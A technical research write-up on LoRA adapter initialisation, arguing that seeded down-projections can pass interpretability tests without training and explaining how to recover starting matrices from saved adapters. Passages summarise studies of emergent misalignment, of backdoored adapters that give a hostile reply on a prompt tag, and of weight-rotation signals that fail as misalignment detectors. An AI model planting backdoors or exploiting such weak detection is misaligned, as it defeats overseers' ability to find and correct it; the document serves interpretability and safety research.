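In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit-length row has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction. Training can multiply that component many times while barely changing the row's direction.

Suppose mathematical and other inputs have means 3.2 apart, and each group has variance 1 in every direction. The mean outputs of a random row for the two groups then typically differ by 0.05 standard deviations. If training moves the row by 0.28 of its length along the direction that separates the groups, the difference rises to about 0.9. Nearly all of the row's selectivity is then learned, even though its cosine similarity with its starting value is still 0.96.

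Now take a seeded row with half its length along the separating direction. Its gap is 1.6 before training, and the same displacement raises it only to about 2.1. Three-quarters of the final gap is inherited. So "A barely moved" supports different conclusions for different starts. For a seeded row that was already selective, it suggests that most of the selectivity is inherited, but for a random row it says little about how much was learned. (The example is the most favourable case for learning, since all the movement goes in the useful direction.)

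### What frozen down-projections show

Zhu and colleagues froze a random A and trained only B, then compared the results with ordinary LoRA and with the reverse setup, which froze a random B and trained A.

| Test | Both trained | A frozen | B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries, BART-large | 43.8 | 42.9 | 42.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries, BART-large | 44.0 | 43.7 | 43.4 |
| MMLU knowledge questions, Llama-2-7B | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.5 |

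The summary scores measure word overlap with a reference. The frozen versions use rank 16 and the full adapter uses rank 8, so that all three train the same number of parameters, but on MMLU all three use rank 32. The MMLU figure for frozen A is doubtful because its four category scores average only about 43. At rank 64, frozen A scored 46.5, and its category scores are consistent with that figure.

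*LoRA-FA*, which also freezes a random A, did about as well in the same study. On STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, it scored 91.2 against 91.5 for LoRA. When Zhu and colleagues tested image classifiers on visual styles absent from training, freezing A at rank 8 improved accuracy on two of three datasets and lowered it on the third.

Linear regression helps to explain why LoRA can work with A frozen at a random matrix Q. Training B then amounts to regressing the required output change on the r numbers in Qx. The best B adjusts to Q and to correlations between inputs, so it can use any useful information that survives the projection. If B is frozen at random instead, the adapter can change the output only along r random directions, however A is trained. Zhu and colleagues prove that in this linear setting, when the layer is much wider than the rank, the loss with a frozen A is, with high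 probability, no worse than with a frozen B. Their theorem doesn't compare a frozen A with a trained one.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, freeze A for a different reason. When clients train both matrices and a server averages each separately, the product of the averages isn't the average of the products. Giving every client the same frozen random A makes the two equal. Sun, Li and colleagues report that this performs more consistently than ordinary LoRA across a range of federated tasks.

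Sun and colleagues also remark that a larger α makes the change in A less significant compared with A0. This fits with Adam, whose step size doesn't grow with α. When α is larger, each step changes the model more, so training can reach a given effective update with less change in A.

Frozen-A results show that an adapter can perform well without learning which directions to read, but they don't show that A learns nothing when it is trained. Zhu and colleagues also trained adapters that started with A at zero and a random B, so every read direction came from training. These adapters averaged 87.8 on GLUE, compared with 87.7 for the usual initialisation.

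### Direct evidence on seeded starts

Most of the movement measurements above are for random starts and don't necessarily apply to seeded ones. Seeded rows have different lengths and often train at different rates, and a nonzero B0 gives A a gradient from the beginning.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tracked the down-projection A through reinforcement learning with two methods, LoRA-RLPO, which starts A's rows as the leading right singular vectors of W0, and LoRA-RLMO, which uses the last ones. At intervals, they measured how much of A's length lay in the space spanned by the starting singular vectors. This share stayed high throughout for both methods, whereas adapters started from cosine or wavelet patterns had little overlap with either set of singular vectors.

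The learning rate alone nearly guarantees this result. The runs lasted 500 steps at 10⁻⁵ or less, so Adam could move an entry by about 0.005 at most. A unit-length row in the model's attention matrices, with 1,536 inputs, has entries of about 0.026. Even if every step had the same sign, the share would fall only to about 0.98. The measurement confirms that the seed survives training at this rate, but it can't show whether the task favours moving A out of the span of its starting directions. It also doesn't count mixing among those directions, so individual rows could have changed more than the share suggests.

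The same paper includes a plot that seems to extend the finding to PiSSA and MiLoRA, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues computed the update as (α/r)BA, without subtracting the starting product B0A0. After training, PiSSA's adapter is concentrated in the leading singular directions of the base weight and MiLoRA's in the last ones. They infer that the initialisation governs the whole course of training, but the plot would show the same concentration if training had changed nothing.

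## Why a seeded down-projection passes tests of selectivity

The usual tests of selectivity can give a positive result on a seeded A before training has changed anything. That result can also persist through training, because A often stays close to its initial values. *AR1-ZO* (2026), which studies training from loss values alone, likewise attributes to B most of an adapter's turning towards useful directions.

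### Four tests at step zero

Analysts commonly use four tests:

1. Find the text on which a row has its largest activations, and ask a language model what the examples have in common.
2. Check how well the row's activation separates two classes of input.
3. Train several times on the same task, and see whether the same read directions appear in each run.
4. Train on different tasks, and see whether the read directions differ.

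The table gives the results to expect before the first optimiser step.

| Test | Random start | Weight seed | Gradient seed | Activation seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from top examples | Mostly vague, a few clear by chance | As clear as labels for the base layer's own outputs | Inputs with large, consistent errors | Main variation or format of the sample |
| Separation of two classes | Weak for a typical row, stronger for the best of many | Same as the base layer's output along uᵢ | Strong if errors are concentrated in one class | Strong if the class difference dominates the variance |
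| Agreement across runs | Almost none, or complete if runs share A0 | Complete | High if the sample gives stable directions | High for the leading directions |
| Difference between tasks | Large but arbitrary, or none if runs share A0 | None | Large if the errors differ | Large if the inputs differ, none if only the labels do |

The entry on labels for random rows is the least certain, because those labels depend on how concentrated the activations are. CorDA and TaRA don't fit neatly into one column. They use sample data to choose among the base layer's outputs, so their agreement across runs and tasks depends on the sample.

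None of the four tests involves B. An EVA adapter starts with B at zero, so its rows can pass all four tests while the adapter has no effect on the model.

### The separation test in numbers

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and two equally common classes of token. The class means are at +2 and −2 along one axis, and every coordinate has independent noise with variance 1. A standard score for separation is the AUC, the probability that a random token from one class has a higher activation than a random token from the other. It is 0.5 for a useless row and 1 for a perfect one. When both classes have normal distributions with the same spread, it follows directly from the standardised gap s defined earlier:

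AUC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The variance along the class axis is 5, of which 1 comes from the noise and 4 from the distance between the means. In every direction perpendicular to it, the variance is 1. The class axis is therefore the direction of greatest variance, and an activation seed will place its first row along it. That row has s = 4 and an AUC of about 0.998, although the seed uses no labels, loss or training.

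A random row of length one has a component of about 1/√1000, or 0.032, along the class axis. Its gap is about 0.13 and its AUC about 0.54, once the analyst has chosen the sign that puts it above 0.5. The best of 3,584 such rows, the number in the earlier 32-layer example, would reach only about 0.63. So in this example, a high AUC from a randomly started adapter would be good evidence of learning. (It would be weaker evidence if the class difference made up more of the total variation. With the ratio of one half used earlier, the best random row would reach about 0.9.)

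A real seed has to estimate its directions from a sample, but with 1,000 sampled tokens the estimated top-variance direction still has an AUC of about 0.99. A gradient seed does about as well from the same sample if the base model makes the same error on every token of one class and none on the other. Its first right singular vector is then proportional to the sum of that class's inputs, which points mostly along the class axis. If the model makes the same error on both classes, the two means cancel in the sum, and the seeded row is no better than a random one. The result for a weight seed depends on how closely the singular vectors of W0 align with the class axis. A singular vector with a component of 0.5 along that axis has an AUC of about 0.92.

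Held-out and permutation tests can confirm that a row is selective, but not when it became so. The seeded row passes a held-out test because it separates new text as well as it separated the sample. It also passes a permutation test, which shuffles the class labels to measure how much separation chance alone would produce. In this example, the row starts with an AUC of 0.998, the highest any read direction can reach. Training can only preserve or lower that score, so an AUC of 0.998 in the finished adapter doesn't reflect any improvement from training.

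### The reproducibility trap

When adapters start from independent random values, agreement between them after training suggests learning. Two unrelated rank-8 down-projections with 4,096 inputs score about 0.002 on the similarity measure that Ban and Ji used. If two that started independently scored 0.5 after training, something must have moved both towards the same directions, most likely the shared task.

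The inference fails if the runs start from the same A0, which can happen by accident. Training scripts often fix the random seed, and two runs with the same seed and adapter layout will usually draw the same A0. Initialisations built from the weights cause the same problem whatever the random seed, but in that case the analyst may notice, because the rows also agree between unrelated tasks.

Gradient and activation seeds are more misleading. Suppose one task has its two classes along the first axis of the 1,000-dimensional example, and another has them along the second. An analyst prepares several EVA adapters for each task, each from a fresh sample of 10,000 tokens. Before training, the first rows of two adapters for the same task have a squared cosine similarity of about 0.94, while for adapters for different tasks it is close to zero. The analyst could mistake this pattern for evidence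 of learned, task-specific features, even though the initialisation produced it.

More runs make the pattern look more convincing without adding evidence about training. For example, ten EVA runs on one dataset all initialise the down-projection with nearly the same calculation.

Matched controls can fail for the same reason, although they normally deal well with unwanted differences between tasks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses them carefully to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as risky financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The study fine-tunes eight open-weight models on thirteen such datasets. For twelve datasets, it also trains a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same configuration and random seed. The controls show almost no misalignment, so the prompts alone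 don't explain the effect.

That design works for comparing behaviour. If the adapters used a random start or a weight seed, it would also work for comparing down-projections, because both would begin with the same A0. It wouldn't work with LoRA-GA, because the harmful and harmless answers give different losses, so the two adapters would start with different read directions despite identical settings. An EVA seed would also differ between the adapters if its sample included the answers.

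Datasets can also differ in ways that nobody intended. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and it seemed to recover within about 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. A seed computed from such data could easily contain a row that separates long answers from short ones, and an analyst comparing the two adapters might mistake that row for a safety feature.

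### A test case: labels for a rank-1 adapter

Ward and colleagues applied the labelling test to an adapter that had clearly learned something. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1, using rank 1 on seven matrices in each of 64 layers, which gives 448 read directions. The adapter closed 73% to 90% of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks.

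For each direction, the language model GPT-5-mini read the 64 contexts with the strongest activations, wrote an explanation of at most ten words, and graded how well the examples fitted it. The top grade, for monosemanticity, required one specific explanation that covered every example. About 22% of the directions received it, roughly the same share as in the comparison group, which consisted of the first 60 neurons of each feed-forward block in the base model. The adapter's directions responded more often than the neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning.

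Ward and colleagues consider the adapter's parity with neurons a good result. Masiak and colleagues cite it as a reason for caution, since neurons often mix several meanings. The comparison is more demanding if neurons are more interpretable, and recent work has been more favourable to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for example, finds that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained specifically to extract interpretable features.

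Either way, the neurons are a baseline that pretraining has already shaped. Comparing the adapter's directions with them shows how those directions rank among the units of a finished model, but not what they looked like before fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues don't state how they initialised A, and they report no control with an untrained A. Nothing in the paper suggests a seeded start, and random initialisation is the common default.

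An untrained control would be useful even with random initialisation. In this control, the same labeller would be given the top contexts for the 448 rows of A0, drawn from the same transcripts. The transcripts are full of mathematics, so almost any direction will have some among its top examples. The labelling prompt also describes each neuron as looking for some particular thing, which may encourage the labeller to find one, although it includes an instruction to note when no clear explanation exists. Both influences would act equally on the trained and untrained rows.

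If 22% of the untrained rows also earned the top grade, that rate would reflect the transcripts and the labeller more than the fine-tuning. With 448 directions in each group, a difference of five or six percentage points would exceed ordinary sampling noise, so an untrained rate of 16% or less would be reasonable evidence that training made the directions clearer. The control would help most with the finding about categories, because a surplus of reasoning-related directions in the trained A over its starting values would be much more informative than a surplus over neurons, which sit at a different point in the network and pass through a nonlinearity.

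The sparse autoencoder that Ward and colleagues trained needs the same control. It rewrites the 448 activations at each token as a combination of about 2,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. Of these features, 62% received the top grade. But 448 random projections of the model's activations would also carry much of what the base model represents, and an autoencoder might find clear features in those too.

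The researchers also tried steering, adding a direction to the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changed, but the results were inconclusive. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal activation, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack, writing words such as "Wait".

The question of origin also applies to *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, which interprets the nine rank-1 adapters of a misaligned model. Some of the adapters produce misalignment only in the context of the fine-tuning data, and the others produce it generally. This is good evidence about what the trained adapters do, but it does not show whether a context-specific adapter learned to recognise that context or learned only what to write when an existing direction responded to it.

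### Deleting rows

Some seeded adapters also pass a test at step zero in which the analyst sets a row's activation to zero and measures how the model changes. This test looks stronger because it measures an effect instead of a correlation. For example, the earlier rank-1 PiSSA adapter for W0 = diag(4, 1) has a frozen residual weight of diag(0, 1). For the input (3, 1), the layer outputs (12, 1). If the analyst deletes the adapter's only row before training, the output becomes (0, 1), so the row looks indispensable because it holds part of the pretrained layer.

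With EVA, deleting a row of A before training changes nothing. After training, deleting it may have a large effect even if A hasn't changed, because the matching column of B has grown from zero. That effect shows that the adapter uses the row's activation, but the row's selectivity may still be entirely inherited from the initialisation. The same applies to the deletion experiments by Ward and colleagues, in which the largest effects came from deleting adapters on feed-forward matrices and in the middle and later layers. These experiments identify the adapters that matter to the output, but the results could have been much the same if training had changed only B.

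Deletion can also be unspecific. Masiak and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA adapters with a backdoor, a fixed hostile reply triggered by a tag in the prompt. In every adapter, they found a set of rows that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. But these sets typically contained between 41% and 97% of all the rows, depending on the model and the layers adapted. In five of the six set-ups, deleting a random set of the same size usually removed the backdoor as well.

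An adapter's effect may not depend on selective reading. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines the vectors that trained LoRA adapters add to a model, using 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated description of the battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors has a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter pushes along nearly the same line on both texts. The size of the push may still vary with the input, because cosine similarity ignores length. But when an adapter mostly adds a similar vector everywhere, a clear label for one of its read directions explains little of what the adapter does.

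### A rotation that also appears on benign data

Research on the write side of LoRA has also lacked a necessary control. At rank 1, B is a single column, the write vector. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues linked a rotation of this vector during training to the onset of emergent misalignment. According to Masiak and colleagues, Isayama, Ramirez and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment as a Distributional Phase Transition in Rank-1 LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the rotation also appears when the training data are benign. The rotation therefore can't identify misalignment by itself. It might still come earlier or be larger in misaligned runs, but showing that requires comparing them with benign ones.

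A write vector can turn even without harmful training data. Adam's first step gives the entries of B nearly equal sizes, and the vector turns as later steps change their relative sizes. It can turn again when the model has fixed one error, such as the format of its answers, and another begins to dominate the gradient.

*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds rotation in ordinary mathematics training. When B starts at zero, the space of output directions that the adapter uses rotates, and at small learning rates it rotates faster under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. When A starts at zero instead, the input directions rotate, with the same difference between the two kinds of training. The paper measures whole subspaces, so it doesn't reproduce the rank-1 result, but it shows that rotation is common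 in LoRA training.

Rao and colleagues tested the rotation signature more directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training it on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice. They followed Turner and colleagues in measuring the path of an adapter vector v. At step t, they took the cosine similarity between

v(t + 5) − v(t)  and  v(t − 5) − v(t)

A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1. The rank-1 adapter showed a spike around step 200 of the first risky phase, but not in the two later phases. Rao and colleagues conclude that such signatures don't consistently track misaligned behaviour.

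The measure needs its own baseline, because the cosine is about 0 when successive steps are unrelated noise, well above the −1 of a straight path. A rise can therefore mean that the gradient has become mostly noise, with no new direction for the model to learn. Rao and colleagues left out very small movements to limit this problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises an experiment matching this description for having no repeated seeds, null model or significance test, and for using a noise threshold that affects which values are plotted. These are fair objections to treating the missing spikes as a firm negative result, and they apply equally to treating a single spike as a sign of misalignment.

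### Do adapter benchmarks reveal a model's geometry?

Some researchers argue that each adapter design amounts to a hypothesis about which directions in a model matter. If adapters initialised from singular vectors outperform adapters initialised from noise, with the same number of trained parameters, the singular vectors probably correspond to something real in the model. For example, with Gemma-7B as the base model, PiSSA scored 77.7% on GSM8K and LoRA scored 74.5%. If this argument held, a good benchmark score would also be a reason to trust the labels of a PiSSA adapter's rows.

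Its proponents acknowledge that a method may outperform others only because it is easier to optimise, and for PiSSA that is a serious problem. PiSSA sets the initial values of A and B but doesn't restrict the values they can reach in training, so a benchmark score reflects how much progress the optimiser made from that start with a particular learning rate and a limited number of steps. The tuned comparison and the sine-wave experiment, both described earlier, suggest that easier optimisation explains much of PiSSA's lead.

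For some other designs, proponents suggest repeating the comparison with plain gradient descent, in case Adam favours one parameterisation. This wouldn't settle the question for PiSSA, because its first update is larger under plain gradient descent too. The learning rate would still need separate tuning for each method.

A more useful comparison keeps the length of the starting rows fixed and varies only their directions, including structured alternatives to singular vectors. The LoRA-RLPO experiment made such a comparison, and its result is narrow evidence that singular directions are special. Designs that restrict the trained update also test this idea better than initialisations do. SVFT, for example, keeps the singular vectors fixed and trains only a sparse set of coefficients that combine them. The natural control is still a random set of perpendicular directions with the same number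 of coefficients, because a good score may only show that a few coefficients are enough.

If better experiments confirmed that PiSSA works because singular vectors are meaningful directions, then the rows of a PiSSA adapter's down-projection would have been meaningful before fine-tuning began. That would be a reason to expect more of the adapter's selectivity to be inherited from the pretrained weights rather than learned in fine-tuning.

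## Recovering the starting matrix from a saved adapter

An untrained control needs A0, and most saved adapters don't include it. A typical download has one file with the trained A and B and another with the configuration. By comparing these files with the base model, one can often identify which initialisation the adapter used, and sometimes recompute A0.

### What the configuration records

PEFT, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, stores the choice of initialisation in a field called `init_lora_weights`. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* lists 0.20.0 as the latest stable version, which offers these settings:

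| Setting | Contents of A0 | Changes the base weight? | Needed to recompute A0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `True` (default) | Uniform random numbers | No | Random state |
| `gaussian` | Normal random numbers | No | Random state |
| `orthogonal` | Random numbers, with a nonzero B0 chosen so that B0A0 = 0 | No | Random state |
| `pissa` | Leading singular directions of W0 | Yes | W0 |
| `pissa_niter_N` | The same, from a randomised SVD | Yes | W0 and random state |
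| `olora` | First rows of R in W0 = QR | Yes | W0 |
| `corda` | Directions from W0 and sample text | Yes | W0 and the text |
| `lora_ga` | Directions from the gradient | Yes | Base model and training batches |
| `eva` | Directions from layer inputs | No | Base model and the text |
| `loftq` | Leading directions of the rounding error in a quantised W0 | Yes, by rounding it | W0 and the rounding method |
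| `mica` | Zeros | No | Nothing |

The field can also be set to `False`, which makes both matrices random and is meant for debugging. It has no option for MiLoRA, LoRA-One, LoRA-DA, TaRA or LoRA-RLPO. People who use these methods have to write the starting matrices into the adapter with their own code, and the field may then still contain the default.

Embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors, are an exception to the first two rows. The Hugging Face library's test file *test_initialization.py* checks that A starts at zero and B at random in these layers, so everything in such an adapter's A comes from training.

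The default setting, `True`, doesn't rule out PiSSA. The example script in MuLabPKU's *Principal Singular values and Singular vectors Adaptation*, the PiSSA team's code repository, changes the field to `True` just before saving the starting adapter. LlamaFactory's *pissa_init.py* (2025), a script from a training toolkit, does the same. If the field still contained `pissa`, PEFT would decompose the base weight again when loading the adapter. So `True` may mean only that PEFT should load the matrices as they are.

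A local path in `base_model_name_or_path` is a reason to look further, because LlamaFactory's script sets that field to the folder with the residual model. Uneven ranks in `rank_pattern` may come from EVA. The training code is better evidence than either field, because calls to `preprocess_corda`, `preprocess_loraga` or `initialize_lora_eva_weights` identify the method directly. Code that overwrites A after PEFT creates the adapter is also worth checking closely.

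### Testing A against the base weight

If the code is missing, the analyst can compare A with W0. A is the saved tensor with `lora_A` in its name, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*. To test for PiSSA, the analyst can apply the similarity measure that Ban and Ji used for two adapters, replacing the second adapter's rows with the first r right singular vectors of W0. The test for MiLoRA uses the last r vectors instead. With 4,096 inputs and rank 16, a random A scores about 0.004 and an untrained PiSSA adapter scores 1. If training moved every PiSSA row by 0.7 of its length, in random directions outside the space spanned by the starting rows, the score would still be about 0.67.

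A score of 0.1 is harder to interpret. Training can pull a random A towards directions in which the inputs are large, and some of these may also be leading singular directions of W0. Comparing individual rows with the singular vectors usually distinguishes a PiSSA start from a random one. Row i of a PiSSA start points along vᵢ, so a table of cosines between the rows and the singular vectors is close to diagonal, apart from signs. There is no reason to expect training from a random start to put the rows in that order. LoRA-RLPO produces the same pattern, but its rows start with length one, while the lengths of PiSSA's rows vary with the singular values.

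OLoRA takes A0 from R, which is zero below its diagonal, so at rank 16 the first 16 columns of A0 contain a triangle of 120 zeros. After a short run at a low learning rate, those entries in A will still be unusually small.

A random starting matrix can also be recognised from its entries. Hugging Face's test suite compares the default A0 with a uniform distribution, and the same comparison works on a trained A that changed little during training. With 4,096 inputs, default rows have a length of about 0.58. The `gaussian` setting uses a standard deviation of 1/r, which at rank 8 gives rows of length 8. EVA's rows normally start at length one, but training can also lengthen a default row to one, so length alone is weak evidence that an adapter started from EVA.

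### What a PiSSA file may contain

A PiSSA adapter saved with `True` is meant to be loaded onto the residual weight. Loading it onto W0 would add the leading components a second time. In the earlier example with W0 = diag(4, 1), the layer's effective weight would be diag(8, 1) before any training.

If the field still contains `pissa`, the saved adapter is meant to be loaded onto W0. PEFT repeats the decomposition, subtracts the result from W0, and then loads the trained A and B. This changes the base model in memory, which can make the next adapter loaded give wrong results. *Different Results When Predicting with Multiple LoRA Adapters in a Loop* (beyondguo, 2024) describes loading several PiSSA adapters in turn onto one model. The first gave the same predictions as it did alone, but the fourth did not. The installed version of PEFT gave no warning, though later versions do.

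Meng and colleagues recommend converting a trained PiSSA adapter into an ordinary one that works with the unmodified W0. In the column layout, the conversion is

BA − B0A0 = [B, −B0] [A; A0]

where [B, −B0] places the columns of the two matrices side by side and [A; A0] stacks the rows. The new adapter has rank 2r. PEFT doubles α as well, which leaves α/r unchanged.

Half the rows of the converted A are the trained ones, and the other half are A0, the matrix before the first training step. An analyst who labels all 32 rows of a converted rank-16 adapter is therefore labelling 16 directions that training did not change. In PiSSA, those 16 are singular directions of the base model.

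The trained half can mislead too. Take W0 = diag(4, 1) again, with A0 = (2, 0) and B0 = (2, 0)ᵀ, and suppose that training changes A to (2, 0.1) and leaves B alone. As before, the first coordinate is large on mathematics and the second on dates. The converted adapter contains:

| Row of A | Column of B | Activation at x = (3, 1) | Contribution to the first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | (2, 0)ᵀ | 6.1 | 12.2 |
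| (2, 0) | (−2, 0)ᵀ | 6 | −12 |

The effective update is [[0, 0.2], [0, 0]], which responds only to dates. Both rows look like mathematics rows, but their mathematical parts cancel. Deleting either row removes the cancellation and changes the first output by about 12, even though the whole adapter changes it by only 0.2.

Near-duplicate pairs of this kind help to identify a converted file. Rows i and i + r of A are almost parallel if A has moved little, and the matching columns of B point in almost opposite directions if B has moved little too. The configuration may also help. With α/√r scaling, doubling both r and α would change the strength of the adapter, so the conversion doubles r but multiplies α by √2. An adapter trained with r = 8 and α = 8 then has r = 16 and α ≈ 11.3, a value few people would choose by hand.

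Training logs can also show the wrong rank. As BenjaminBossan (2024) explains in *ENH*, PEFT has to adjust r and α in the saved configuration, but it used to change the configuration in memory as well. A script that logged its settings after saving could therefore record rank 16 for an adapter trained at rank 8.

PEFT does not support converting an adapter that combines α/√r scaling with separate ranks or α values for different layers, because the weight file doesn't store each layer's scale. An analyst who knows the scales can still convert it by hand.

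### Recomputing A0 from the base weight

The simplest way to recover the starting matrix for PiSSA and OLoRA is to apply the original configuration to the base model and save the adapter before training. MiLoRA requires the training script's own initialisation code. The base model must be the exact version used in training, loaded at the same numerical precision.

The user beyondguo had kept only the trained adapters, so couldn't convert them directly. A PEFT maintainer advised using the same random seeds to restore the adapters' initial state, or retraining if that was impossible. An exact SVD doesn't require the same seeds, because A0 depends only on W0 and the settings, apart from signs and rounding. The user's conversion appeared to succeed and gave no error message, but PEFT still ran an SVD when it loaded the result, and the discussion ends without a confirmed fix. Comparing the converted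 model's outputs with the original's would reveal such a failure.

Several details can make a recomputed A0 differ from the real one:

- **Signs.** Reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the SVD valid, so another computer may return the opposite pair. B0A0 stays the same, but a trained row that has barely moved will seem to have reversed. The remedy is to flip the row of A0 and its column of B0 together. The trained row shows which sign is right, provided that training turned it by less than 90 degrees.
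- **Randomised SVD.** The fast version begins with random numbers. At rank 16, Meng and colleagues' measure of its error fell from 0.0020 with one iteration to 0.0004 with 16. Directions with nearly equal singular values are the hardest to reproduce, because a small error can mix them. This often affects MiLoRA even with an exact SVD, since the smallest singular values of a large matrix tend to lie close together.
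- **Scaling.** LlamaFactory's script sets α = 2r by default. If the code divides the singular values by α/r before taking square roots, the rows of A0 are shorter by a factor of √2. Their directions don't change, but subtracting an A0 of the wrong length from A would produce a false training effect.
- **Quantisation.** With a 4-bit base model, the analyst needs the original W0, the rounding method and the number of iterations. Meng and colleagues used five iterations in some experiments and one in others, and the two give different starting matrices.

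If the residual weight still exists, it can also be used to recover the row space of A0 without knowing the initialisation method. Subtracting the residual from W0 gives (α/r)B0A0, whose rows span the same space as those of A0. For PiSSA and MiLoRA, an SVD of this difference also recovers the individual rows, up to sign and the scaling just described. An SVD cannot identify the individual rows for LoRA-GA, because all the nonzero singular values of B0A0 are equal and any rotation of the rows fits equally well. Rounding can make each entry of a residual stored in 16-bit bfloat16 wrong by up to 0.4%, which matters most when B0A0 is small.

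### Recomputing A0 from data

Recomputing A0 for CorDA, LoRA-GA or EVA requires the original sample, and reproducing it exactly requires the same batches. PEFT's configuration contains neither. The first version of EVA's code for the library, proposed by sirluk in *[FEAT] New LoRA Initialization Method*, kept a reference to the data in the configuration. A maintainer asked for a different design because the configuration should be a small text file.

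Recovering the starting matrix requires the initialisation settings as well as the data sample. By default, PEFT's version of EVA ignores tokens that the training loss ignores, such as the prompt, whereas Paischer and colleagues kept the prompts in their commonsense experiments. EVA also has an optional whitening step, which Hugging Face describes as helpful for images. For LoRA-GA, the documentation recommends 64 to 128 batches and lists three alternatives to the usual choice of directions, one of which picks them at random.

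An approximate A0 may still be useful. EVA's leading directions barely depend on the order of the minibatches, so a new sample from the same dataset should recover them well. The later directions are less certain, but an analyst can repeat the calculation on several samples and rely only on the rows that agree. If the data are private, the residual weight may still show which space a CorDA or LoRA-GA initialisation spanned. EVA has no residual weight, so its A0 cannot be recovered without the data or an early checkpoint.

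### Recomputing a random A0

Recovering the starting matrix under default LoRA initialisation requires the random seed or a checkpoint saved before the first training step. The seed works only if the script draws its random numbers in the same order as the original run. For example, a new classification head may use some of them before PEFT creates the adapter. A different library version or list of adapted layers can also change the result.

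A wrong guess at the seed is easy to detect. With 4,096 inputs, the cosine between two unrelated random rows has a standard deviation of about 0.016. Even if training rotates a row by 70 degrees, its cosine with the correct starting row is still 0.34, more than 20 standard deviations from zero. An analyst can therefore try common seeds, such as 0 and 42, and recognise the correct one by cosines far from zero.

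An early checkpoint is a reasonable substitute for the starting matrix. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten Adam steps change each entry by at most about 0.002, compared with a typical starting size of 0.009. Many runs begin with a lower learning rate, which makes the change smaller.

### What to save at training time

Saving A0 and B0 avoids nearly all of this work. For 224 matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096 at rank 16, they take up about 117 megabytes in 32-bit precision. They have to be saved after the last initialisation step and before the first optimiser step. With EVA, that means after `initialize_lora_eva_weights` has run, because creating the adapter doesn't fill A with EVA's directions.

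A complete record would also include:

- the original configuration, from before any script changed `init_lora_weights`, together with the training code and library versions;
- the exact version and precision of the base model, any quantisation settings, and the residual weight if there is one;
- for data-based starts, the sampled examples in order, the token mask and the method's settings;
- the random seed, and the trained adapter in its unconverted form.

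Before training begins, it is worth loading the saved starting adapter with its frozen weight and comparing the outputs with the pretrained model's. Hugging Face tests PiSSA and OLoRA this way, with a tolerance of one part in a million. A larger mismatch could mean the adapter is attached to the wrong base weight, which is much easier to correct before training.

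## Measuring what training added

An analyst who has A0, either saved or reconstructed, can use six measurements to separate inherited selectivity from learned selectivity. The first four need only the two adapters, the base weight and some text. The fifth needs new training runs, and the sixth needs changes to the running model.

### 1. Run the same test on A0 and A

If a test suggests that a row of A is selective, the analyst should run the same test on the matching row of A0 and report the difference. The earlier PiSSA adapter for W0 = diag(4, 1), with r = α = 1, starts at A0 = (2, 0) and B0 = (2, 0)ᵀ. As before, the first coordinate is large on mathematics and the second on dates. Suppose training ends at A = (2, 0.2) and B = (2, 1)ᵀ, the mean mathematical input minus the mean date input is (3, −3), and each coordinate has variance 1 within a group. The trained row then has a standardised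 gap s of 2.7, but the starting row already had a gap of 3.0, so training made the row slightly worse at telling mathematics from dates.

Both rows should get the same inputs, recorded from the base model. Repeating the comparison with inputs from the fine-tuned model shows how much the adapters in earlier layers contribute.

The text should also be new to the seed. Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, show how much this can matter. Their method, PivotLoRA, seeds A with the directions of greatest variance at the token positions from which the model makes its prediction. To check such a subspace before training, they compute

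ρ = tr(UᵀSU) / tr(S)

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, and S is the scatter of the class means around the overall mean. So ρ is the share of the difference between classes that the subspace captures. In BERT-base, a small language model with 768-dimensional representations, a random rank-8 subspace captures about 1%.

On AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, the leading eight directions captured 84% with 64 labelled examples. When Subedi and colleagues computed the directions from one half of the examples and the class means from the other, the figure fell to 39%. They attribute the fall to the smaller samples. Reusing examples probably inflated the first figure too, because with only 16 examples the eight directions captured at least 70% on all six main tasks. On RTE the share then fell from 70.5% to 28% as the sample grew to 256.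 Sixteen centred points span at most 15 dimensions, and their class means lie in the same small space, so eight leading directions will capture much of almost any difference between them. Even so, 39% is almost 40 times the chance level, and no adapter training had taken place. (These figures come from the model's final layer, not from the inputs to each adapted matrix.)

Above rank 1, the gap for a single row depends on how BA is factorised. A useful companion is the largest gap that any combination of the rows can reach:

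s_max(A) = √[(Aδ)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ)]

Here δ = μ₁ − μ₂, and C is the within-group covariance from the definition of s. Replacing A with MA leaves s_max unchanged. With 16 rows to combine, some combination will always show a large gap on the sample used to find it, so the analyst should find the combination on one sample and measure its gap on another.

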